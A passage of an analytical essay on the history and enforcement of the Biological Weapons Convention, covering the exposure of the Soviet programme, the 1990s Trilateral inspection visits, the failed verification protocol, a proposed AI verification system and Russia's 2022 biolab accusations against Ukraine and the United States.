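In September 1981 the United States announced that it had evidence that lethal mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, had been used in Southeast Asia. On 1 October it protested to the Soviet embassy in Washington about toxin and chemical attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and raised Sverdlovsk again in the same meeting. The Soviet diplomat dismissed it all as propaganda, according to the CIA paper.

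The Reagan administration kept making the two accusations together. From 1984 it reported Soviet violations to Congress every year. In the opening sentence of *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from the mid-1980s, the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Moscow of both keeping an offensive programme and supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia.

The bee droppings discredited the charge about toxins, known as the "yellow rain" accusation, but the charge about the weapons programme was true. Wampler and Blanton point out that the administration had even understated the programme's size. Still, anyone who had seen Washington make one serious mistake had reason to doubt its other claims. Roberts blames the affair for much of the later distrust of American evidence among friendly governments. He thinks arguments about compliance had become highly political because the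 administration wanted to rally the West against the "evil empire".

That is one analyst's judgement, and nobody measured how much credibility the United States lost. Governments also had an older reason to be sceptical. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had been accusing the United States of biological attacks since 1949, and every accusation was a fabrication. A neutral diplomat in the mid-1980s could easily have concluded that both superpowers were using accusations of biological warfare for propaganda.

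### Exchanging information

In September 1986 the second review conference agreed on the first confidence-building measures. Members would report each year on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and encourage scientists to publish their work and meet colleagues abroad. The third conference, in 1991, added forms on defensive programmes, vaccine factories, national laws and any offensive or defensive work since 1946.

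The promise to report was political rather than legal, and in most years of this period fewer than half the members sent anything. Members that did report could leave things out. According to another chapter of the VERTIC yearbook, the forms were not public, and diplomats said that the United States had failed to declare some of the biodefence work that the *New York Times* revealed in 2001. If even a government that considered itself compliant left out secret projects, an incomplete form was poor evidence of cheating.

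The 1991 form on past programmes mattered most for the Soviet case. Russia submitted it in 1992 and within months promised to clarify its answers. Kelly thought the form, which covered research and development after 1946, did not require enough information to judge how large a programme had been or whether a country had really dismantled it.

The new emphasis on openness at least gave diplomats an occasion to ask questions. A Soviet official at the 1986 conference had mentioned a report on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, so the American embassy asked for a copy. It received two and a half pages, according to a cable from the U.S. State Department (1988). In the same cable, the department complained that the Soviet side was dealing primarily with private American groups and asked it to use official channels as well. In May 1989 the department requested more information about the Sverdlovsk facility,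 reminding Moscow of a recent speech in which its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had praised openness. Five months later Pasechnik defected, and the Americans no longer had to rely on such requests.

### Private pressure on Gorbachev

President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989, some weeks after the defection, but did not mention biological weapons. The same month, a Soviet memorandum recorded a decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, saying they knew of a large secret programme. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the Soviet papers that Hoffman published support 14 May.

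Three days after the protest, James Baker, the American secretary of state, went on a sightseeing trip with Shevardnadze. In the car, with only their interpreters present, Baker gave him a short paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Bush raised the subject with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker supplied another paper in July. On 1 August Shevardnadze gave Baker the official reply, which a group of officials had drafted in Moscow: "We have no biological weapons." Hoffman notes that Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs, where he wrote that lying was always unproductive.

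Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme, and finds that they did not succeed. Gorbachev did respond to the pressure in 1990 by inviting British and American experts to visit some of the institutes, which was a considerable concession while his government was still denying everything.

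The two Western governments had larger interests at stake. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016) lists the topics on which officials briefed the British prime minister before she met Gorbachev that month: biological weapons, German unification, Lithuania, arms control, Western aid, a royal visit and the British embassy's residence. Powell (1990), in *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*, described a friendly two-and-a-half-hour talk that was interesting mainly for Gorbachev's views on Germany and NATO.

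Gorbachev was also politically weak. He faced food shortages, independence movements and, by 1991, hardliners who would soon attempt a coup. Publishing Pasechnik's evidence might have harmed a leader whom the West wanted to keep in power, and might have ended the talks on Germany. Withholding it, however, let Gorbachev go on lying with almost no consequences.

### The visits of 1991

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after the two sides had negotiated over the length of each visit, access, recording, vaccinations and team size. Kelly, a microbiologist who took part in these visits and all the later ones in Russia and the West, writes that the long talks gave the Soviet side time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

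The team had chosen sites that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. The two sides also argued over a chamber for testing how an explosion would spread germs. At Koltsovo in Siberia, home of the Vector institute, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, but could not explain why the virus was there. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said a set of milling machines was for grinding salt.

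Kelly says that neither these visits nor the later ones produced a "smoking gun", but they let the team compare what it saw with what Pasechnik had described. The explanations the team heard were often absurd. The exchange at Koltsovo also shows why inspectors want to talk to ordinary staff, who may not all know what their superiors have decided to deny.

Gorbachev's invitation had come without conditions, but by late 1990 the Soviets expected to visit American sites in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four of them. Three had belonged to the weapons programme that Nixon ended, and the fourth made vaccines for the armed forces. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, the team found old fermenters, decaying storage bunkers and the remains of a line for filling weapons. They claimed that the United States had mothballed its programme and could restart it.

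Kelly regards this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations, and he is very probably right. Alibek, one of the Soviet participants in the visits, confirmed after defecting that his side had practised deception before and during them. But the claim would have been hard to disprove from the equipment alone, because a factory abandoned for twenty years can look rather like one kept in reserve. Western teams soon faced the same difficulty in Russia.

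### Yeltsin's admission

Yeltsin went further than Gorbachev soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Wampler and Blanton, he privately told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 4 April he decreed pensions for the victims' families, and on 11 April he banned work in breach of the treaty. The Moscow newspaper *Izvestiya* concluded in a headline on 27 April that such work must have been under way and that "We Were Deceived", as translated in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

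In an interview published on 27 May, Yeltsin repeated what he had said to Bush. He complained that Russian experts had tried to hide the truth from him, but said he had "caught them red-handed". He told another interviewer that he had kept quiet for so long about Sverdlovsk, where he had been party chief, because nobody had asked him.

Western governments had good reason to take Yeltsin's admission seriously, since it embarrassed his armed forces. But they had early evidence that he could not, or would not, enforce his decree abolishing the programme. The families apparently never received the larger pensions. New defectors said that the violations had continued, and on 22 August Britain and the United States protested again. Leitenberg calls Yeltsin inept and uninterested in the matter, and says he seemed to think a decree would be enough to end the programme.

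US, UK and Russian officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992. In a joint statement, the three governments said that Russia had ended offensive research, closed its test site, dissolved the responsible department of the defence ministry, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funds by 30 per cent. They said Russia would also investigate the Leningrad institute with foreign experts present.

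*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reported that the American officials who presented the agreement were convinced that Yeltsin was sincere, but wanted Russia to demonstrate that it had stopped. One official said that they did not accept everything the Russians had claimed, and doubted that even the Russians at the table knew all the facts about the previous twenty years.

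### The Trilateral process

The mutual visits and talks that followed became known as the Trilateral process. American officials told Dybvik that their teams would have "unprecedented access" to the sites of concern. For Russian military laboratories, however, the three governments left the terms to a working group, which was to consider unrestricted visits on a reciprocal basis. Leitenberg overstates this agreement when he says that Russia had committed itself to opening them.

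| What officials announced in September 1992 | What happened by 1996 |
|---|---|
| Western teams could see the whole of each facility | Russia kept them out of neighbouring plants by defining each site narrowly |
| They could take samples and make recordings | An agreement of May 1993 limited both |
| Russians would visit American civilian sites only if the first visits to Russia went well | Russians visited three American sites in early 1994, while Western doubts remained |
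| Working groups would study monitoring, defence, conversion and past programmes | A single working group met twice |
| A working group would discuss visits to military sites | Russia did not open its military sites |

The inquiry into the institute in Leningrad, by then renamed St Petersburg, began badly. Russian academics conducted it over four days in November 1992, with British and American observers. Kelly says that in practice the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russians concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing improper, but the observers did not believe this.

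The May 1993 agreement protected commercial secrets and introduced managed access. The host may restrict what inspectors see but is expected to reassure them in other ways, such as by briefing them or answering their questions. Managed access is one way to balance transparency against security. In Russia, it gave officials who wanted to hide something a respectable way to do so, and each unexplained restriction made the inspectors more suspicious.

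Western teams visited two production plants and two institutes in October 1993 and January 1994. Each round of visits covered only four sites, so the boundaries of each site mattered a great deal. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, and the Russians denied that the institute at Pokrov was connected to a related one. The parties eventually adopted a legal definition of a site instead of a geographical one. The Russians offered to open the adjoining premises only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

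Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams found signs of a weapons programme that had operated after the treaty took effect. They saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs, and spaces built for weapons-filling lines. Biological containment was also stricter than the current work required. The teams reported only to Washington and London, and their reports remained secret. The Russians never had to answer a written finding, and other members of the treaty could not judge the evidence.

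Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994, including two to sites in Indiana and Connecticut owned by the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the teams in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The Indiana site still held the decayed remains of an anthrax plant from the Second World War. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed the company. Pfizer's reaction nevertheless alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry, whose opposition contributed to Washington's decision to reject the draft protocol in 2001.

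The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War, but the Russians suspected it of making anthrax itself. British officials helped the company prepare, and Kelly says it handled requests for access comfortably and showed that it had never done forbidden work. He was a British adviser, though, and he does not say whether the Russians were convinced.

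The US government stood to gain from visits to Russia, but Pfizer, a private company, bore the risk of the return visits. Coe and Vaynman's account of the trade-off treats a state as a single actor, so it leaves out this division of gains and risks. A government may need to persuade its own companies before it can offer access.

### How the talks ended

At a meeting in London in April 1994, the three governments discussed "Rules of the Road" for future visits. These would have limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives in advance. Britain and the United States also gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but Russia did not return the gesture. It made its own presentation in Moscow that autumn, which Kelly says fell far short of what the others expected. (He dates the Moscow meeting to October, while a British minister's answer in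 Hansard puts it in September.)

In November 1994 a British defence minister could still say only that the three countries were talking "with the intention of establishing confidence" in Russian compliance (Hansard 1994). Senior diplomats met again in London in October 1995 and began a new dispute over sites that had been active before 1975. They also could not agree on how to get access to facilities outside their three countries, such as those in other former Soviet republics.

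The last step came in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart, Warren Christopher, who never replied. When the treaty's members met in Geneva that November, they mainly discussed a verification regime that would apply to all of them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference edges towards overhaul* (1996).

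Leitenberg blames Russia's negotiators for the failure of the talks, and says that President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly. Kelly also holds Russia mainly responsible, because it would not account fully for the past or open the military sites. But he describes a loss of will on all sides. The subject competed with other problems in relations with Russia that looked easier to solve. Washington could easily have answered Primakov's letter, although nothing in the previous two years suggests that Russia was about to open its military laboratories.

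Refusal is stronger evidence of cheating by a state that has recently hidden a huge illegal programme than by one with a clean record, though an honest government might also have refused because transparency can compromise security. Kelly thought it only "remotely possible" that Russia had stopped.

### What the process achieved, and Kelly's lessons

The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about these sites, which made it reasonable to believe him about others. They also showed that the violations had continued until 1991. Obolensk dismantled equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed some of their work, though Kelly is unsure how much of this the visits caused. Several of the inspectors later applied what they had learned to their work in Iraq.

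Kelly also credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission in 1992. If he means the September agreement, the order of events does not support this, because the admission came months earlier. But the visits of January 1991 and the private protests may well have influenced Yeltsin.

In drawing lessons from the failure, Kelly was especially critical of reciprocity, because it turned an investigation of Russia into an exchange in which Russia could make accusations too. He thought tougher negotiators might have avoided it, but conceded that it kept the process going. His concession seems stronger than his criticism, because Russia could have refused one-sided inspections. Iraq had to accept them after losing a war, whereas Russia was a nuclear power whose cooperation the West wanted on many other matters.

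His lesson about intelligence fits the evidence well. Without Pasechnik, the team would not have known which institutes to visit or which explanations to doubt. After Alibek defected, Western officials also had a witness who had seen more of Biopreparat and had helped to deceive them. Because the visits depended on such intelligence, they worked best where the inspectors already knew most, and they could not establish how much was going on in places no defector had described.

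Kelly also wanted the accused state to provide a full account of its past work before visits began, so that inspectors would have something to check. This would help a government that had stopped cheating, such as one that wanted to expose its predecessors. It would be little use against a government that was still cheating, which would write a false account, as the short declarations of the 1980s had already shown.

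He also warned that politics and other intelligence can influence what inspectors conclude. Western experts who had all the reports still disagreed about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival. Access to factories and laboratories had therefore reduced disagreement about the programme's past much more than about its current state.

### Paying the weapons scientists

While the talks were failing, Western governments were paying former weapons scientists to do peaceful work because they feared that unpaid specialists would sell their skills abroad. Between 1990 and 1996 the institute at Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff, and a former director wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

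The main channel for funding former Soviet weapons scientists was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1992 with money from the United States, the European Union, Japan and others. By early 1999 it had spent nearly $190 million, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Some of this paid for grants of about $400 to $700 a month, when even senior scientists often did not receive their salaries of about $100. Iran reportedly offered up to $5,000 a month, and Russian scientists knew of at least five colleagues who had accepted.

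Leitenberg found that almost no weapons knowledge spread, but the grants were probably not the main reason in the early years, when the danger seemed greatest. The centre concentrated at first on nuclear and missile experts, and by 1996 only 4 per cent of its projects involved former biological weapons specialists. The share rose to about 15 per cent in 1998. Before then, the scientists' reluctance to leave their families and country probably did more than foreign money to keep them at home.

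The aid also carried a risk. Some members of Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Supporters replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Highlights Downside of Helping ex-Soviet BW Centres* (2000) describes a warning from Congress's auditors about a US plan to spend another $220 million over four years on the former weapons centres, which had received $20 million since 1994. The auditors said the money could sustain expertise at institutes still capable of military research.

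The programme had mixed results in rebuilding trust. Foreign scientists who worked regularly in a laboratory could learn more about it than inspectors on a two-day visit. Leitenberg says this access gave assurance that the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites were doing legitimate work. Kelly was less satisfied, because the projects seldom revealed anything about the past and many senior directors who had taken part in the illegal work still had their jobs.

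None of this extended to the armed forces. In December 1998 Russian and American officers agreed in principle to visit each other's biodefence sites, but in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main Russian military laboratories were still closed. The money probably lowered the risk that weapons and skills would spread, and it built some confidence in particular institutes, but it did not persuade Western governments that the Russian state was keeping the treaty.

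### Iklé's penalties and the actual response

Iklé discussed political, economic and military penalties, and the West relied mainly on political pressure. During the crucial years it applied that pressure mostly in private, which spared Moscow any public anger. The United States had some economic leverage because it had tied part of its disarmament aid to Russia's commitment to arms control. It generally preferred to keep the aid going, although in 2002 it refused to certify that Russia was complying with the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

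Washington did not restore its biological arsenal or respond to the discovery with a punitive build-up. Iklé thought that a violation should convince the injured country that its rival was aggressive. But in 1990 Moscow was also allowing Germany to unite and negotiating large cuts in its forces, so Western leaders could believe that it was cheating on one treaty and still conclude that it was becoming less dangerous.

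German unification was the kind of long-term policy that Iklé thought might make a government hesitate to punish a violator. He did not foresee that the injured countries would pay the violator's scientists. Paying them was sensible once the Soviet Union had collapsed, because the greatest danger then came from weapons and experts leaving the country. But a government considering a secret programme today would find little in this record to deter it.

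The people most responsible were not penalised either. Yeltsin had promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the military officials who had run the programme for decades. According to Leitenberg, these officials had advised Yeltsin in January 1992 to continue the programme, and they kept their posts.

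## Whether the ban on biological weapons survived

The treaty that the Soviet officials had broken stayed in force, and states went on joining it. Whether the ban survived depends on what one expects of it. Five signs would suggest that it did: no state uses biological weapons, no state openly keeps them, governments accused of having them deny it instead of defending it, membership grows, and violators face consequences. The first four could all be present while several members cheated in secret, as was largely the case in the 1980s. They are therefore better evidence of the norm than of compliance.

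### Use and possession

There is no confirmed case of a state using biological weapons in battle since the treaty took effect in 1975. Some people suspect that Rhodesian forces spread anthrax in the late 1970s, but nobody has proved it.

The treaty also covers toxins, and there the record is worse. In 1978 an assassin in London killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with ricin, a poison from castor beans. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and the Russian authorities said he died of natural causes. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, had killed him and that the Kremlin was responsible (Pandora Report, a George Mason University newsletter, 2026). If they are right, a permanent member of the Security Council used a toxin to murder a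 prisoner, which is far from germ warfare but is not a peaceful purpose of the kind the treaty allows.

No government since 1975 has claimed a right to biological weapons or announced that it had them, but several have had them secretly. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. South Africa, a member of the treaty from 1975, ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq was the most serious case after the Soviet Union.

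Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War required it to. The same terms created the UN Special Commission, whose inspectors had powers that nobody has ever had under the treaty. Iraq told the inspectors it had done only a little research. When they visited Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory, in 1991, Iraq told them the plant was civilian.

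Inspectors uncovered the programme largely through suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and Iraq could not explain where about 17 tonnes had gone. On 1 July 1995 it admitted making anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The inspectors had the Al Hakam plant demolished the following year.

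The inspections in Iraq are the best evidence that outsiders can uncover a hidden biological programme, and that "unverifiable" is too strong a word for the ban. Inspectors had established large-scale production before Hussein Kamel defected, but they learned about the filled weapons only afterwards. Their work also took four years and depended on Iraq being defeated and under sanctions, and on suppliers being willing to share their records.

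### Accusations and denials

The most regular accusations come from the U.S. government's annual compliance reports. The early ones dealt only with the Soviet Union, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which covers the reports from 1984 to 2020. The U.S. State Department (2025) discussed four countries in its April report.

| Country | American finding | What the country has said |
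|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Denies it, reports "nothing new to declare" each year, and accuses the United States and Ukraine |
| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Declared in 1990 that it had nothing to report, and has declared nothing since |
| China | Does toxin research with possible military uses, and has not shown that it dismantled an earlier weapons programme | Has sent declarations every year since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive programme |
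| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research | Has declared "some defensive studies" but no biodefence programme |

All four deny the charge or have not admitted it. In 2015, after foreign analysts raised suspicions about an institute that supposedly made pesticide, North Korea dared the entire US Congress to visit it.

The State Department says outright that Russia and North Korea are in violation, but on China it reports concerns and a lack of information. A laboratory that could make a weapon on demand may look exactly like one that does only lawful research, and on Iran the department concedes that it has difficulty telling some lawful health research from forbidden work. It also concedes that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

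The published evidence is thin even on Russia. The report cites Russia's secrecy, its failure to show that it dismantled the Soviet programme, and expensive renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad that once developed viruses as weapons. Pandora Report mentions a new maximum-containment laboratory at a similar facility. A defensive programme might need the same buildings. Some of the department's text also seems old, since it describes 2025 as "nearly 30 years" after Yeltsin's decree of 1992. The department also states that Russia has never revealed any defence ministry site in its declarations. The Soviet declaration of 1987 listed five, so this seems wrong unless the department counts only what Russia has submitted since then.

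In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department's annual report for offering little evidence. The classified version may contain much more. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust the US government, which was right about the Soviet programme in 1984 but wrong about mobile germ laboratories in Iraq in 2003. Russia's record and its closed military sites justify strong suspicion, but the public evidence does not establish what is happening inside those sites now.

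Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials returned to the old position that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. Yeltsin had admitted to one, but his admission was useful only as long as his successor stood by it. In one way the denial shows respect for the norm against biological weapons, because Moscow could have blamed the defunct Soviet regime and chose to deny everything. The denial also does practical harm, because nobody can check that Russia has dismantled a programme when Russia says there was nothing to dismantle.

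### Membership and penalties

The treaty needed 22 ratifications to take effect. It had 144 members in 2001, 165 in 2011, 184 in 2022 and 189 in May 2025. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) still gives 189 in November 2026. The State Department counts one fewer because the United States does not recognise the Palestinian accession. No member has ever withdrawn. Over 110 members sent in the yearly declarations in 2024, whereas fewer than half did in most years before the mid-1990s.

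Growth on this scale shows that governments want to be seen supporting the ban, but it shows little about restraint, since joining requires almost nothing of them and most of the recent members never had any use for the weapons. The states that had not joined by the end of 2024 are more interesting. They include Israel, which had not signed, and Egypt and Syria, which had signed but not ratified. All three have dangerous neighbours, and Syria has a record of using poison gas.

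The ban is weakest in penalizing violations. In May 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that supported them. The United States held no talks with Russia that year about Russian compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Iraq faced far harsher penalties, but for defying the terms of a ceasefire.

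The response to the Navalny finding shows why penalties are hard to organise. According to Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, the European governments announced the finding at the Munich Security Conference, not at a BWC meeting. Stricker (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, proposed that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect suspect Russian sites, and that Russia lose its voting rights there if it refused. The BWC has no inspectorate and no organisation from which a member could be suspended. In June 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on 15 people and one organisation over the persecution of Navalny, but according to Pandora Report, most of them had been involved in an earlier attempt on his life, a nerve agent attack in 2020.

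### The attempt to add inspections

Collective penalties require a finding that many governments accept, and in the 1990s the members tried to create a body that could produce one. Their expert group, VEREX, began in 1992 with technical questions. It considered what each of 21 measures could detect and what it might expose. The measures ranged from reading scientific publications and studying satellite images to interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and leaving instruments in place.

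They favoured combinations of measures because the measures could reinforce one another. An inspector can compare a declaration with a factory's records, and the staff can then explain any differences. The inspectors in Iraq soon did something similar when they compared import records with what officials had told them.

Negotiations on a binding protocol opened in January 1995. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would require members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other sites. A small inspectorate would make short visits to a random selection of the declared sites. A member that suspected cheating could ask for an investigation of a particular site or outbreak, though the host country would keep some control over what inspectors saw.

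On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. He argued that it would not improve verification or do much to deter cheating. So many ordinary sites could make germ weapons that no list would cover them all, and a violator could use a site it had not declared. Visits to countries that were complying could expose biodefence work and trade secrets. Pfizer's experience with Russian visitors had made the industry nervous about this. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken its controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

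Three British supporters of the protocol, Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, called the American decision to reject it a huge mistake. Supporters replied that nobody had promised certain detection, and that the protocol should be compared with a treaty that had no inspectors. A cheat would have to keep its declarations, records and staff's accounts consistent for years. Chemical companies were already inspected under the ban on chemical weapons. Critics of the decision also pointed out that American negotiators, under pressure from industry, had pushed for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits, and that Washington then rejected the result for being weak.

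The American case against the protocol was strongest on routine visits. Experts who toured Soviet institutes in 1991 found no conclusive proof of cheating even with a defector's information, so a short visit to a site chosen at random would seldom do better. It might do harm if a cheat could cite a clean visit as evidence of innocence. The case was weaker on investigations, because the protocol would have let members request one without going through the Security Council, and Washington offered no real substitute.

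In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year. For the next two decades, members discussed subjects such as laboratory safety and national laws but did not negotiate on verification.

### The working group and the AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group is to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, transparency, and help for a country that suffers an attack.

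On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because the United States had blocked the verification protocol.

Such a system could help with the kind of work that exposed Iraq. Software can compare millions of purchases, publications, patents and satellite images and pick out a country that buys far more growth media than its hospitals need. But it could not show what was happening inside a closed building or establish why a scientist was growing anthrax. Most of its alarms could also be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 relevant laboratories in the world and 10 of them do forbidden work. A system that catches nine in ten offenders and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent sites would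 produce 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Inspectors would still have to visit all of the roughly 109 flagged sites, and the treaty does not provide any inspectors.

Making the system one "that everyone can trust" may be the hardest part. A government that the system accused would ask who had trained it and on whose intelligence, much as governments already ask about American compliance reports.

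The working group has more modest aims. At its session in August 2026, it made progress on a body to review scientific developments, including on how often that body should report. NTI says members remained divided over transfers of materials and technology, with some wanting easier access for peaceful purposes and others wanting to keep their right to refuse. After the session, the group had five days of negotiation left to finish the report.

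The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with no agreed text. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged members to reach consensus that week so that the tenth review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027. He noted that the treaty still has no permanent scientific body, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The proposals in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* include the scientific mechanism, measures on cooperation and "a path towards" stronger verification, but not an AI verification system. Even if members agree to all of these proposals, the treaty will still have no inspectors at the start of 2027.

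### An accusation that nobody could settle

The lack of inspectors protected the Soviet Union when it violated the ban, and in 2022 it also made it hard for Ukraine and the United States to clear themselves of accusations that they had violated it.

After invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the Pentagon was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* calls this untrue. Ukrainian scientists run the laboratories to detect and respond to emerging diseases, with support from the Pentagon's Biological Threat Reduction Program. But the money did come from a defence ministry, and some of the laboratories did handle dangerous germs, facts that were easy to make sinister.

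Russia used both of the treaty's procedures. At its request, the members held a consultative meeting under Article V in Geneva that September, where the United States and Ukraine answered its questions. The meeting worked by consensus, so Russia's disagreement was enough to prevent any conclusion. In October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, with a file of about 310 pages, and proposed a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's fifteen members. When the Council voted on the proposal on 2 November, only China joined Russia in supporting it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

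Russia had failed to persuade the countries that abstained, but their abstentions did not clear Ukraine or the United States. Inspectors did check a second Russian allegation that autumn, that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to the places Russia had named, and on 3 November, the day after the Security Council vote, the agency reported that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Other governments could cite that report without trusting either Ukraine or the United States.

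The biological accusation never received such an answer, and it resurfaced unexpectedly in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, announced "new evidence" of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), the official release, criticizes secrecy and risky pathogen research but does not allege weapons work.

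Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) pointed out that the laboratories were not secret. The Pentagon had published a fact sheet about them in March 2022. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the declassified material did not mention 120 laboratories. Pandora Report describes the material as four slides, two of them copied from a Russian briefing.

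A week later Russia's defence ministry called the release further evidence that Ukraine had violated the treaty, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). If Pandora Report is right about the slides, Moscow was citing some of its own material as American confirmation. Ukraine again denied the charge. Sputnik's *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, says a Russian diplomat told a UN committee in October that Moscow's legitimate questions still had no clear answers.

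Inspections would probably not have ended Russia's accusations, because Russia could have said that the inspectors went to the wrong rooms. But they would have given the ten states that abstained an independent account. The UN's existing mechanism could not provide one, because it investigates the alleged use of biological weapons, and Russia alleged that they were being developed.

### The treaty or the weapon?

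Guterres told the Geneva session that for over 50 years the BWC had helped prevent a catastrophe. A sceptic would say that armies avoided these weapons because they were ineffective, and that the treaty is wrongly credited.

On use in war, the sceptic has the stronger case. The great powers mostly refrained from using germ weapons long before 1972. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on germ weapons in the 1940s without using them on any scale. In the American staff paper of 1969, the reasons for rejecting the weapons were practical, not legal. Iraq had gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and had germ warheads ready in 1991, but it fired neither germs nor gas at the coalition. Fear of American or Israeli retaliation explains that better than the treaty, which Iraq had not yet ratified.

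The sceptic's explanation works less well for possession. The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran large programmes, so at least two governments thought the weapons were worth having. Other countries with the necessary skills, such as Germany and Japan, have apparently not tried. The treaty may be part of the reason, but so may their alliances with a nuclear power.

The two explanations also overlap. The treaty forces governments to hide their weapons, which makes an already unattractive weapon even less useful. This effect was probably small in the Soviet case, because the Soviets were already keeping their weapons secret before the treaty.

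Records from governments that considered a programme after 1975 and decided against it would help to show which explanation is right. It would support the sceptic's view if officials wrote that the weapons were useless, but if they wrote that the weapons would be useful and that breaking the treaty was too risky, then the treaty was part of the reason they held back. Hardly any such records are public. Comparing members with non-members is easier but less informative, because a state that wants the weapons has a reason not to join.

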